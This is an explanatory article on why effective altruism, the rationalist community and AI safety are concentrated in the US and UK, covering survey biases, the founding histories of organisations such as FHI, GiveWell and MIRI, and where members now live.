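# Why effective altruism, LessWrong and AI safety are concentrated in the US and UK, and how that affects who joins

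## The three communities and what surveys can say about them

Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the AI safety community are overlapping networks that share readers, donors, conferences and staff, and outsiders often mistake them for a single community. Many of their employers, funders and larger gatherings are in a few American and British cities, where the communities also started. None has a membership list, so most figures on who belongs, where they live and how they joined come from voluntary surveys.

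Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its premise is that some charities and careers do far more good than others for the same money or effort, so choosing well matters about as much as trying hard. Members' causes include malaria, farmed animals and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many members, though far from all, accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The standard source on members' views and choices is *EA Survey 2024*, one of a series that the research organisation Rethink Priorities conducts and analyses. In it, 29 per cent of respondents said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, slightly fewer said it was giving money, and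 26 per cent said they were still building skills. Nearly half were vegetarian or vegan.

Belonging to EA is a matter of degree. Members range from people who have pledged a tenth of their income to people who read a newsletter and argue about it with friends. Survey respondents rate their own involvement on a five-point scale, and "highly engaged" means the top point. Members don't have to join a local group, and most respondents in the movement's two oldest strongholds hadn't. In 2024, 22 per cent of American respondents and 26 per cent of British ones belonged to a local EA group.

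The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong, related blogs and local meetups, and its members share an interest in better reasoning and in risks from AI. They write long posts, put probabilities on their beliefs, and check whether the things they called 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 62 per cent of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results, and more than half worked or studied in computing, including 15 per cent in AI. Membership is looser than in EA, since a person can read the site for ten years and never post or meet anyone, and the census organiser also invites people who call themselves "rationalist adjacent" to take part.

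The AI safety community is the people and organisations whose stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Some do technical research, such as working out what goes on inside a model or testing it for dangerous abilities. Others write policy, train newcomers or make grants. They work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits, and they disagree a lot about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon one might come. This is the closest of the three communities to a profession, because people belong mainly through their work. It doesn't include everyone who publishes safety research, since an engineer can write a paper on making image classifiers more reliable without considering severe risk.

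### Where they overlap

An invented but ordinary case is a physics student in Manchester who reads Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists follow, and goes to a meetup of its readers. Someone there persuades him to join effective altruism, and he pledges a tenth of his future income. A year later he takes an online course on AI risk, gets a place on a summer research fellowship in Berkeley, and joins the safety team of an AI company. He belongs to all three communities and probably gets the link to every survey.

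A security engineer's job can put her squarely in the AI safety community even though none of the usual survey links would ever reach her. For example, an engineer in Toulouse might spend ten years breaking into banks' software at the banks' request, then be hired by a government institute to test whether new AI models can help criminals do the same. She may never have opened LessWrong, and she may give to a food bank because it is nearby.

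The EA and rationalist populations also differ, even where they overlap. In the 2020 EA Survey, 90 of 2,056 respondents reached the survey through links on LessWrong or a forum for readers of Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, these respondents averaged 2.6 on the five-step engagement scale, against 4.0 for people who came from the movement's own EA Forum. The two populations also differ in politics. In the 2024 surveys, 28 per cent of LessWrong respondents chose "libertarian", compared with 7 per cent of EA respondents, though the two questionnaires offered different lists of labels.

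### From first contact to a job

People in the field talk about a pipeline, the steps from first hearing of the ideas to a job. Someone hears of the ideas through a friend, a podcast, an article or a blog. If they stay interested, they read further and perhaps find a group, in their town or online. The next step is often a course, typically a few weeks of set reading and discussion. The step after that is a fellowship, which is some months of supervised research or policy work, usually with a stipend and often in a hub. A hub is a city with enough members, employers and shared offices that people move there for the community or the work. The last step is a job, which may mean moving again.

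Some people skip steps, as the engineer in Toulouse did by going straight to the last one. The average EA survey respondent in 2024 had first got involved at nearly 27, so the idea that people join the movement at university and graduate with a job offer is at best half right.

People drop out at every step because they lack money, a visa, an acceptance letter or interest. Those who drop out early seldom fill in a community survey, so the surveys are much better for describing the people who got through than for counting those who didn't.

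### How people end up in the data

There is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so Rethink Priorities surveys whoever responds to links it shares through newsletters, forums, local groups and earlier respondents' email addresses. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. The number who answered the question on gender fell by 41 per cent, from 3,245 in the previous survey in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The counts alone don't show whether the movement shrank or its members grew tired of taking the survey.

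Percentages can hide a fall like that. The US share of respondents was about 35 per cent both times, so the number of Americans answering fell about as steeply as the total. The reported margins of error also don't account for people who chose not to respond. Men made up 68.8 per cent of the 2024 sample, with a 95 per cent interval from 66.7 to 70.9. That interval allows only for chance variation in sampling, so it would be just as narrow if half the women in the movement had ignored the survey.

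Less engaged people probably answer the survey less often, as the survey team itself suspects. This kind of bias can badly distort estimates of how committed members are without changing the ranking of countries. Suppose, for illustration, that highly engaged people are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, wherever they live. In 2024, 41 per cent of British respondents were highly engaged, against 24 per cent of Americans. Correcting for the assumed bias would lower the British share of the movement from 13.5 per cent to about 12 and raise the American share from 34.4 per cent to between 35 and 36. Oxford's share would fall by about a third, because 72 per cent of its respondents were highly engaged. The estimated proportion of highly engaged members would change most, falling from roughly 28 per cent to 11.

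Local organisers can also skew the results. If a group leader urges everyone to respond, nearly the whole group may do so, and in a small country the group may be most of the community. Estonia, with a little over a million people, supplied 1.9 per cent of respondents in 2024, or about 39 people. Ten more Estonian responses would have raised that share by a quarter, while ten more from the United States would have barely changed the American share. Organisers' appeals probably also inflate the rate of group membership, which was 40 to 80 per cent of respondents in many countries outside the US and Britain. People in an older community who stopped going to meetings years ago may still see the survey on a forum, whereas people in a new one may hear of it only through the group's mailing list.

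Each channel for the 2020 survey had its own link, so the data give a rough idea of how much the route to the survey affects the results. Rethink Priorities found that 39 per cent of all respondents lived in the US, compared with 22 per cent of those who came through local groups and 65 per cent of those from LessWrong or Slate Star Codex. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme. Even if five times as many people had come through the rationalist links, the overall US share would have risen only to about 43 per cent. Respondents who refused any further EA surveys are the closest available proxy for people who never respond. They were clearly less engaged than the most willing group (3.0 against 3.7 on the scale), yet 40 per cent of them lived in the US, against 39 per cent of the most willing. (The commentary beside that table calls the reluctant group "substantially less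 US-based", which appears to be a mistake.) The broad finding that more of the movement lives in the US than in any other country therefore seems safe, but a shift of two or three points between editions is weak evidence of a real change.

The LessWrong figures are less reliable. According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, Scott Alexander started the census and other volunteers later took it over. It drew 3,083 people in 2016, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024, when the organiser acknowledged promoting it less. Nearly all of the drop between 2023 and 2024 was among first-time respondents, who fell from 349 to 119, while those who had taken an earlier census fell only from 166 to 140. This illustrates the bias towards committed members. The 2024 sample is also very small to divide by country, with only 19 British respondents.

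One way around this is to use a bigger sample. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 respondents, helped by an email to every subscriber. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) uses them as a stand-in for rationalists in general. Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser of the LessWrong census, concedes that ACX and LessWrong readers may differ but is "mostly going to shrug" about it. That is probably fine for broad comparisons with the general public, but less so for questions about who joins a community, since subscribing to a popular newsletter takes a few seconds and requires no commitment.

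AI safety has no regular survey on this scale. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately and got about 375 replies in all. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the researchers' survey, which had about 125 replies. Each questionnaire took around fifteen minutes, and completing it earned a $40 donation for a high-impact organisation. One reader guessed that the busiest and most involved people would have skipped it. The usual worry about the EA Survey is the opposite, that the most involved people are overrepresented, and nobody has the data to settle the question.

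As of early October 2026, the 2024 EA Survey appears to be the latest edition with published results. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* was still summarising its answers in February 2026, using the roughly 1,850 people who had rated causes. The survey team had mentioned a shorter interim survey and then another full one, but no results from either seem to be out. *Take the 2025 EA Forum user survey* (2025) is easy to mistake for a new edition, but it is for a separate survey of EA Forum users by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). LessWrong's newest census ran from December 2025 to early January 2026, with an analysis promised for the end of January. LessWrong's *Surveys*, a dated list of such posts, still showed no results for it in June 2026, so the 2024 census, with results from March 2025, is the one to use.

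### Why a difference between countries is not yet an effect of place

The engagement gap, 41 per cent in Britain against 24 per cent in the US, might exist because living in Britain makes people more committed. It is at least as plausible that committed people move to Britain, where several of the movement's organisations have had their offices. In 2024, a third of respondents in Britain had come from another country, against an eighth of those in the US. The gap narrows but doesn't close when Rethink Priorities excludes Oxford. Migration could still explain some of what remains, because London also draws people who come for the work.

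Americans rated their satisfaction with the community 6.9 out of ten, Britons 7.0 and other Europeans 7.4. Some of this apparent national difference arises because people who have been in EA longer tend to be less satisfied wherever they live, and the US and Britain have more long-standing members.

The older editions of the survey don't help separate recruitment from migration. Rethink Priorities attributed the geographic pattern in the 2019 data both to where the movement had recruited best and to where its young, highly educated members were likely to move. In 2020 it asked only where people lived, so a Brazilian who had moved to London for a job counted the same as someone who grew up there. It added a question about country of origin in 2022. The answers show that people moved, but not whether they joined before or after moving.

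One way to measure the effect of a place is to follow the same people before and after they move. Another is to compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship in a hub with those who narrowly missed out. The first is possible in principle, because most respondents log in or leave an email address, but about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents whom the survey team could have traced did not reappear in 2024. Some will have left the movement, while others will have skipped the survey or used a new address, and the data do not distinguish between them.

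## How the communities came to start in Oxford, New York and California

In 2000 there was no hub for people to move to. The organisations that later drew people to Oxford, San Francisco and Berkeley began with a handful of staff each. The three obvious explanations for their locations are that the founders already lived there, that the donors did, or that the AI industry was there. The founders and their colleagues have written and talked about those years at length, so these explanations can be compared with the decisions people made, and no single one accounts for all the cities.

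### Oxford

The oldest of the British organisations was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group that studied subjects such as human extinction and superintelligent AI. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded it in 2005, had already been in Oxford for several years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* traces its funding to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. Bostrom had met Martin, and when he heard through another Oxford philosopher that Martin planned to fund research on the future at the university, he made his case to the university's fundraisers. (According to FHI legend, the two men sat next to each other at a donors' dinner, but the details are now unclear.) Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for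 three years.

FHI existed because of Martin's money, and it was in Oxford because Bostrom was already there and the money was for Oxford. Bostrom would have struggled to find similar funding elsewhere. Anders Sandberg, one of his first hires, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders wanted prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, none of which FHI had. He says the Oxford school that Martin endowed supplied 60 per cent of the institute's funding up to 2016.

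Effective altruism started in Oxford. In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities, and found that many friends and colleagues were interested in doing something similar. He and Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Giving What We Can's history and REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, both date the launch to November 2009. The University of Oxford (2022) gives the month as December, which is probably a mistake.

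One of the people Ord persuaded was Benjamin Todd, a student at Ord's old college who heard him speak at the chaplain's weekly talk. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd remembers signing the pledge about a week later. In February 2011 he and MacAskill gave a talk to 20 to 25 people on which careers do the most good. By Todd's count, about six of them changed careers because of it. Three of the six joined MacAskill that year in starting the careers advice organisation that became 80,000 Hours. The Centre for Effective Altruism was also founded in 2011, as the legal parent of both projects, and the founders coined the phrase "effective altruism" while choosing its name.

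The founders started in Oxford because they worked or studied there, not because they had compared it with other cities. They stayed despite the premises, which were at various times a balcony over a college dining hall, tables in the social sciences library and a small room behind an estate agent's. Early salaries were about £15,000, close to the minimum wage. Todd thinks that much of the first money came from an American couple, Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, so if the organisation had moved to be near its donors, it would have left Britain in its first year.

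Oxford had long attracted ambitious philosophers from other countries. Bostrom took his first degree in Gothenburg, and Ord grew up in Australia. A movement that began with moral philosophers writing in English was therefore more likely to start in Oxford than in Gothenburg. The university's name later helped with publicity. Giving What We Can got a lot of early press as a story about Oxford academics giving away their money, and 80,000 Hours used the same method, with a press officer's help, to get MacAskill onto BBC radio's *Today* programme.

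The work could have happened almost anywhere. When 80,000 Hours had only three full-time staff in Oxford, they went to Chiang Mai in Thailand for the weather, and Todd wrote much of the organisation's career guide there. In 2015 80,000 Hours went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for start-ups, on its second application. Todd applied because he wanted to learn how to grow, and location was not a factor. The organisation later moved to America and then came back.

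### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of money. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff. By then its most important funder was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. A large part of the second grant went unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

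People who were there disagree about who was to blame for this. Sandberg describes a slow suffocation by bureaucracy, and his colleagues joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had once taken to get a small grant into FHI's account. But Ough also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member of staff, who wrote that being uncooperative repeatedly did FHI serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. In its public statement, the university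 mentioned only a regular review of how it organises research.

The Global Priorities Institute, a group in the same faculty with related interests and a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI. So the faculty probably objected more to how FHI operated than to what it studied. FHI's staff had considered leaving the university but hesitated because they valued the Oxford name. Its AI governance team left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism was never part of the faculty. It shared Trajan House, an office building on the edge of the city, with FHI in FHI's last years. When the university closed FHI's rooms, the other occupants stayed.

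### GiveWell's move from New York to San Francisco

GiveWell researches charities and recommends the most effective. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in New York in 2007, while they were working at a hedge fund in the region. Four years later they met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as Karnofsky recounts in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012). The couple planned to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes through a new foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell decided in 2012 to move to San Francisco, and by February 2013 it had moved and was sharing an office with Good Ventures.

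GiveWell's move provides the best evidence in this history for the donor explanation, because GiveWell published its reasons at the time. Its *Self-evaluation* for 2012 says that moving would let it work more closely with Good Ventures and might help it reach other large donors. Supporters had suggested that rich people in Silicon Valley were less committed to existing causes, whereas the major donors GiveWell had met in New York often sat on several charity boards and had largely settled their priorities. GiveWell's contacts in finance also knew few other large donors, while its contacts in technology knew many. GiveWell called all this a hypothesis and acknowledged arguments on the other side.

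GiveWell also decided to move because it found that, even after more than five years on the East Coast, its network in San Francisco was already about as strong as its network in New York. Moving might bring in donors it could never have met from New York, and it would lose little if they didn't appear, as long as staff kept visiting New York. With five full-time employees and one part-timer, it was also very easy to move.

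Good Ventures had barely started spending in 2012, but it was already a large source of the donations GiveWell influenced, which gives some idea of its pull on GiveWell. That year it gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities and made another $1.1 million of grants in which GiveWell had a significant role. GiveWell's preliminary figure for all the donations it had influenced that year was a little over $8.5 million.

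AI had very little to do with GiveWell's decision to move to San Francisco, which was about where to find donors for causes such as malaria nets. GiveWell's recommendations were in global health and poverty, and in May 2012, the year it decided to move, Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the best-known organisation working on AI risk. The technology industry mattered because it had made Moskovitz rich. GiveWell Labs, the small team that worked with Good Ventures on other causes, only later grew into Open Philanthropy and became a major funder of AI safety groups, including FHI. GiveWell's move helped to place that funder in San Francisco.

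### From Atlanta to Berkeley

The organisation Karnofsky declined to recommend was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the three years after its founding, Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem instead.

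The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started in Georgia. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. Its first important Californian backer was the investor Peter Thiel, who offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations in a fundraiser that opened on 20 December 2005, more than ten months after the move. These dates fit poorly with the claim, sometimes made in the community, that MIRI, like GiveWell, moved to be nearer its funders. Thiel joined the advisory board in February 2006, and he and his foundation remained important funders until 2015.

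The institute may have moved in the hope of finding somebody like Thiel, and it may also have been looking for staff. In April 2003 Yudkowsky had told supporters that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and there were far more programmers around Palo Alto than around Atlanta. The chronology gives no motive for the move, and MIRI's own history doesn't mention it, so the evidence shows only that the money came afterward.

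Even less is on record about MIRI's shorter move to Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. MIRI was presumably there by July 2013, when it opened a Twitter account called MIRIBerkeley, and it is there today. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, started in the Bay Area because its founders were already there. It grew up around the institute, which announced the new group's name in its progress report for April 2012.

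### Readers everywhere, meetings in a few cities

The rationalist community's founding documents came from a group blog with no single home city. Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote most of the essays that made his name, began in November 2006. Sandberg counts it among FHI's outreach efforts, while Timelines credits Robin Hanson, an American economist and FHI research associate. Both descriptions are fair, since the blog had the backing of FHI in Oxford and involved Hanson in Virginia and Yudkowsky, its leading contributor, in California. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog as the starting material for LessWrong.

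The network was older than the blog and began online. In the 1990s, Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, a mailing-list community of people enthusiastic about radically improving human biology and lifespans. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met through the same list. So some founders of the Oxford and Californian institutes were reading each other's emails to the list before either institute existed.

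A reader in Warsaw could read a new LessWrong post as soon as a reader in Berkeley could, but had far fewer people nearby to discuss it with in person. If one reader in fifty ever goes to a meetup, and a meetup needs ten regulars to survive, then a city needs 500 readers to keep one going. A city with 200 readers would have only four people attending, so a hundred such cities would hold 20,000 readers and no lasting group. Real readers are less predictable than this, but with any such threshold, a readership spread across the world will sustain meetups in only a few places, mostly large English-speaking cities with many programmers and students.

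The institutes then got some of the readers to move. In 2009, the year LessWrong opened, the Singularity Institute set up a visiting fellows programme. The institute described the site as a key place for recruitment, and many of the fellows had first discovered the institute there. Someone could therefore go from reading posts at home to working in the Bay Area without having met a rationalist in their own country.

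Something very similar happened in Oxford, where 80,000 Hours took on interns around 2012 who travelled from the United States, Canada and elsewhere to work unpaid, except perhaps for a small travel grant. Rob Wiblin, an Australian who later became its head of research, arrived with one suitcase while his future colleagues were still arguing by email about where he would sleep. He ended up in the house of a landlord called Ken, where so many new arrivals stayed that Todd half-seriously credits Ken with helping to get effective altruism going. Few people can afford to work like that, but those who did got to know everyone.

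People can take the Giving What We Can pledge without a local group, and it spread much further than any set of meetups. By 2022, according to the University of Oxford, more than 7,000 people in 95 countries had taken it. The organisers could have done more to help these people meet others nearby. One early proposal, the High Impact Network, would have sent ready-made materials to new effective altruism groups around the world so that beginners could present the ideas. Todd argued strongly against it, because he expected badly run events and thought good online articles would do more. His fear about the events was reasonable, but a movement that puts its effort into articles and keeps its staff in one city will tend to have colleagues in only one country, even if its readers are in many.

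Conferences were concentrated in the same places. The Singularity Institute's annual Singularity Summit began at Stanford in 2006, and through 2011 it was always held in the Bay Area or New York. Amy Willey Labenz, who produced the last three summits that the institute ran, later organised some editions of EA Global, effective altruism's main conference. MIRI eventually paid for groups elsewhere to run research workshops under the name MIRIx, but by then the communities' centre was well established.

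### The AI companies

DeepMind began in London in 2010, apparently mostly because its founders were there. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were Londoners, and Hassabis had met the third founder, Shane Legg, at University College London. The city had good universities but almost no AI industry. Thiel was an early investor, so the company could get Californian money without moving to California, and it kept its headquarters in London after Google bought it in 2014. It had contact with the Oxford group very early. In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference where Bostrom was circulating an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of AI more capable than people.

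*Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was a bestseller. Ough notes that Elon Musk praised it in public and became a donor to FHI, and that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In December 2015 Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in San Francisco. Some of the worry behind the company had come from Oxford, but it was never likely to open there, because Altman lived and worked in the Bay Area, as did a large share of the engineers whom Google and its rivals were paying to build neural networks. The industry explanation fits OpenAI better than any organisation founded earlier.

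Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in the same city in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, had known people in the older network for a decade. In May 2011 he was on a phone call that began a long exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, about whether the Singularity Institute was doing useful work.

In Berkeley the causes are harder to separate. Stuart Russell, who had been a professor at the University of California, Berkeley since the 1980s, long before MIRI came to the city, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. His case looks like Bostrom's, since both started a center at the university that already employed them. The Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which both work on making advanced AI safe, followed in Berkeley in 2021. By then, any one of several things would have been reason enough to be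 there. The city had MIRI, CFAR and a large rationalist community, OpenAI was a train ride away, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had come from OpenAI.

### How much depended on a few people

Donors do not usually need their grantees nearby. Tallinn, an Estonian, helped to match donations to the Singularity Institute in California in 2010, and Open Philanthropy sent FHI its £13.3 million from San Francisco. GiveWell was unusual because it was helping Good Ventures to choose its grants and hoped to meet the founders' friends, both of which are easier to do in person. If Tuna and Moskovitz had lived in Brooklyn, GiveWell would very likely have stayed in New York, and much of effective altruism's American money and staff might be there now.

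The Bay Area would probably have become a centre for AI safety whatever Yudkowsky had done in 2005. Once the leading AI companies were there, people who wanted to study their models, advise them or recruit from them had good reason to follow. If the Singularity Institute had stayed in Atlanta, it might have ended up as an outpost, or moved ten years later. Its early arrival probably did affect the kind of community newcomers found, since there were already people in Berkeley who had read LessWrong for years, lived in shared houses, attended the same workshops and used the same vocabulary.

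Individuals mattered more in Oxford than in New York or California. Oxford had no AI company, and its one large donor had come because of the university. If Bostrom had lived in another country and Ord had chosen another profession, Oxford would still have had plenty of moral philosophers, but there is no particular reason to think any of them would have started a movement.

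## Where members and organisations are now

Nearly half of the people who took the 2024 EA Survey lived in the US or Britain, which together have about 5 per cent of the world's population. According to Rethink Priorities, 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the US, 13.5 per cent in Britain, 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe and 20 per cent in the rest of the world. After the US and Britain, the largest shares were in Germany (7.0 per cent), the Netherlands (5.8), Canada (4.8) and Australia (3.9).

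Low- and middle-income countries, which together are home to more than four-fifths of humanity, had about 7 per cent of respondents, or some 145 people. Roughly 70 of them lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines, which have more than three billion people between them. New York City had about as many respondents. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* showed a similar imbalance, with China and India together making up 1.4 per cent of respondents, the same share as Sweden.

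### Change since 2018

In the 2018 survey, the American share was 36.3 per cent and the British share was 16.2 per cent. Taken at face value, the American share had fallen by about two points by 2024 and the British share by almost three. Changes that small could come from a different mix of survey links, and the American share had risen to 39 per cent in 2020 before falling.

The share of respondents living outside the US, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada has changed more, rising from 22 per cent in 2018 to 26 in 2019, 31 in 2020 and, by subtraction, about 36 in 2024.

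These two sets of figures seem inconsistent for 2018. If 22 per cent of respondents lived outside the five countries and 52.5 per cent lived in the US or Britain, then a quarter must have lived in Germany, Australia and Canada. Those three countries had about 16 per cent in both 2020 and 2024. The 2018 country shares may have been calculated from a total that included people who skipped the question. If so, the combined US and British share among people who answered was nearer 60 per cent, and the fall since 2018 is more than twice as large as it looks.

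The later editions don't have this problem. The two countries' combined share was 55 per cent in 2019, 53 in 2020, 49 in 2022 and 48 in 2024. There probably was a real decline, and it has slowed or stopped since 2022. Rethink Priorities interprets the figures the same way.

The decline came mainly from newcomers. In 2019 most of the longest-standing members lived in the US or Britain, while most of the newest lived elsewhere. A movement's make-up changes slowly when each year's recruits are a small part of the total. Some new recruits will also move to Britain or the US later, so a recent cohort may be more spread out now than in ten years.

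Americans in the survey were also further into their careers. In 2024, 15.5 per cent were students, compared with 23.4 per cent of British respondents and 28.2 per cent of other Europeans. British respondents were about two and a half years younger than Americans on average, but in both countries people had been in the movement for a long time relative to their age. Many of them presumably joined young, when there was little effective altruism in other countries.

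### Cities

In 2024, 6.7 per cent of respondents lived in London, 5.7 per cent in the San Francisco Bay Area, 3.8 per cent in Washington and 3.3 per cent in New York. Together, that is just under a fifth of the sample, and Rethink Priorities found that most respondents lived outside the major hubs.

In 2019, 40 per cent of survey respondents lived in a city with fewer than ten other respondents. Few of them were probably suburbanites who had entered, for example, "Daly City" instead of "San Francisco". When the survey team checked the 2018 data by hand, only 47 people, about 2 per cent of the sample, lived in a smaller place within roughly 50 kilometres of another city on the list.

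Britain's members are more geographically concentrated than America's. Half of the British respondents lived in London, which has about an eighth of the country's people. In the US, 37 per cent of respondents lived in the Bay Area, Washington or New York.

The Bay Area's share has fallen from 9 per cent in 2019, when it was the largest hub, while London's has stayed close to 7 per cent. Washington's has risen, apart from a spike in 2015, perhaps because more members now work on policy. Organisers' appeals to take the survey also affect city figures, so the survey team warns against reading these trends as growth or decline. The Bay Area's share may have fallen because members left, or because people there came to think of themselves as working in AI safety and stopped answering surveys about effective altruism.

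### Who moved and who was recruited there

The survey's question about country of origin helps to separate recruitment from migration. In 2024, 34.1 per cent of respondents living in Britain had come from another country, compared with 12.4 per cent in the US. Switzerland had by far the highest share, at 62 per cent, mostly from Germany and then France. The share was about a third in the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand, while almost all respondents in Poland were originally from there.

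These percentages put a rough upper limit on how much migration contributes. They imply that about 96 respondents in Britain and 89 in the US came from abroad. If all of them had joined the movement in their home countries and then moved, the British share of the survey without them would be about 9 per cent instead of 13.5, and the American share about 30 instead of 34.4. The two countries would still have 39 per cent between them instead of 48, so international migration accounts for less than a fifth of their combined share. Counting the Americans and Britons who have moved abroad would make its net effect even smaller.

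People from abroad make up a much larger share of respondents in Britain than in the US, in good part because many respondents in Britain live in London. In the 2021 census, about two in five Londoners had been born abroad, compared with about one in eight people in the rest of England and Wales. If respondents in Britain were typical of the places where they live, around 27 per cent would have come from abroad. The actual figure is 34 per cent, and some of the gap must arise because young graduates move between countries more than other people do. In the US, the share of respondents who came from abroad is slightly below the immigrant share of the general population.

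Most of the people who moved to Switzerland may well be students. At least a third of respondents there were students, one of the two highest rates of any large group in the survey, and a German who goes to Zurich for a degree is not necessarily moving because of effective altruism.

Few respondents have moved away from poorer countries, but they make up a large share of the respondents who come from those countries. In 2022, 1.8 per cent of respondents gave India as their country of origin, but less than half that share lived there. The largest group of those who had left had moved to the US. Counting people by residence therefore understates the reach the movement has had in India.

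The survey has no equivalent figures for moves within a country. Someone who moved from Ohio to Berkeley for a job counts as an American living in America, though the move is more than twice as far as one from Warsaw to London. The Bay Area could depend heavily on people from elsewhere in the US, and the national figures would not show it.

### Respondents per million people

The 2024 survey had about 715 respondents in the US, 281 in Britain and 39 in Estonia. These totals favour large countries. Divided by populations of roughly 340 million, 69 million and 1.37 million, they come to about 2 respondents per million people in the US, 4 in Britain and 29 in Estonia.

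Britain's lead over the US comes almost entirely from London. The city has about 15 respondents per million people, roughly the same as the Bay Area, while the rest of Britain, even including Oxford and Cambridge, has about 2.4.

Per-capita rates are unreliable for small countries because one or two respondents can completely change a country's rank. Iceland has about 390,000 people, so one respondent puts it ahead of the US and two put it ahead of Britain. Britain would need 69 more respondents to raise its rate by one per million. Rethink Priorities notes that many countries are in the top ten one year and have no respondents in another. A reader suggested leaving out countries with fewer than five or ten respondents. The survey team replied that this would unfairly exclude small countries that consistently do well, and that it is safer to compare rates over several years. The rankings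 still correlate reasonably well from one edition to the next.

The number of respondents from New Zealand doubled between 2018 and 2019, while most countries' numbers fell along with the total sample. New Zealand ranked first in the table that year, and would have done so even with 25 fewer respondents. The increase could reflect good recruitment or just a good effort to promote the survey.

Estonia had 39 respondents, so its high rate doesn't depend on one or two answers. A bigger concern is that Estonian members may have been more likely than British members to take the survey. Nobody knows the real response rates, but if, hypothetically, nine in ten Estonian members and one in three British members responded, the true rates would be about 32 and 12 per million, and Estonia's lead would shrink from sevenfold to less than threefold.

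Among places with at least ten respondents in 2019, Oxford, Cambridge and Blackpool had the most per inhabitant. Blackpool, a seaside resort in the north of England, had the EA Hotel, which gave cheap or free lodging to people working on effective altruist projects.

### Engagement by place

In Oxford, 72 per cent of respondents put themselves in the top tier of involvement, compared with 51 per cent in Washington and 49 per cent in London. The share was 41 per cent in Britain as a whole, 28 per cent in the rest of Europe, 24 per cent in the US and 25 per cent in the rest of the world. Respondents in Toronto and Seattle most often chose the middle of the scale.

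The wording of the scale helps to explain Oxford's figure. In the 2019 version, the top tier's examples are leading an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation, and the tier below mentions going to an EA Global conference or applying for career coaching. These things are much easier in a city with offices and conferences. A teacher in Recife who gives away a fifth of her salary might reasonably place herself lower than an office manager in Oxford. In 2019, 24 per cent of British respondents had worked at an EA organisation at some point, compared with 17 per cent of Americans and 7 per cent of people outside Europe and the US.

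Access to jobs and events doesn't seem to fully explain how engaged people are, though. In 2019, respondents in the rest of the world had the largest shares in the bottom engagement tiers, but by 2024 their share in the top tier matched that of Americans. It may have become easier to be heavily involved from elsewhere, or the survey may now reach mainly organisers in countries with few members.

Highly engaged members have also spread out more than the membership as a whole. The US and Britain had 60 per cent of highly engaged respondents in 2019. In 2024 they had almost exactly half, estimated by multiplying each region's share of respondents by its rate of high engagement. The same estimate puts continental Europe slightly ahead of the US. Rounding in the inputs could change that order, but it is too small to explain the ten-point drop.

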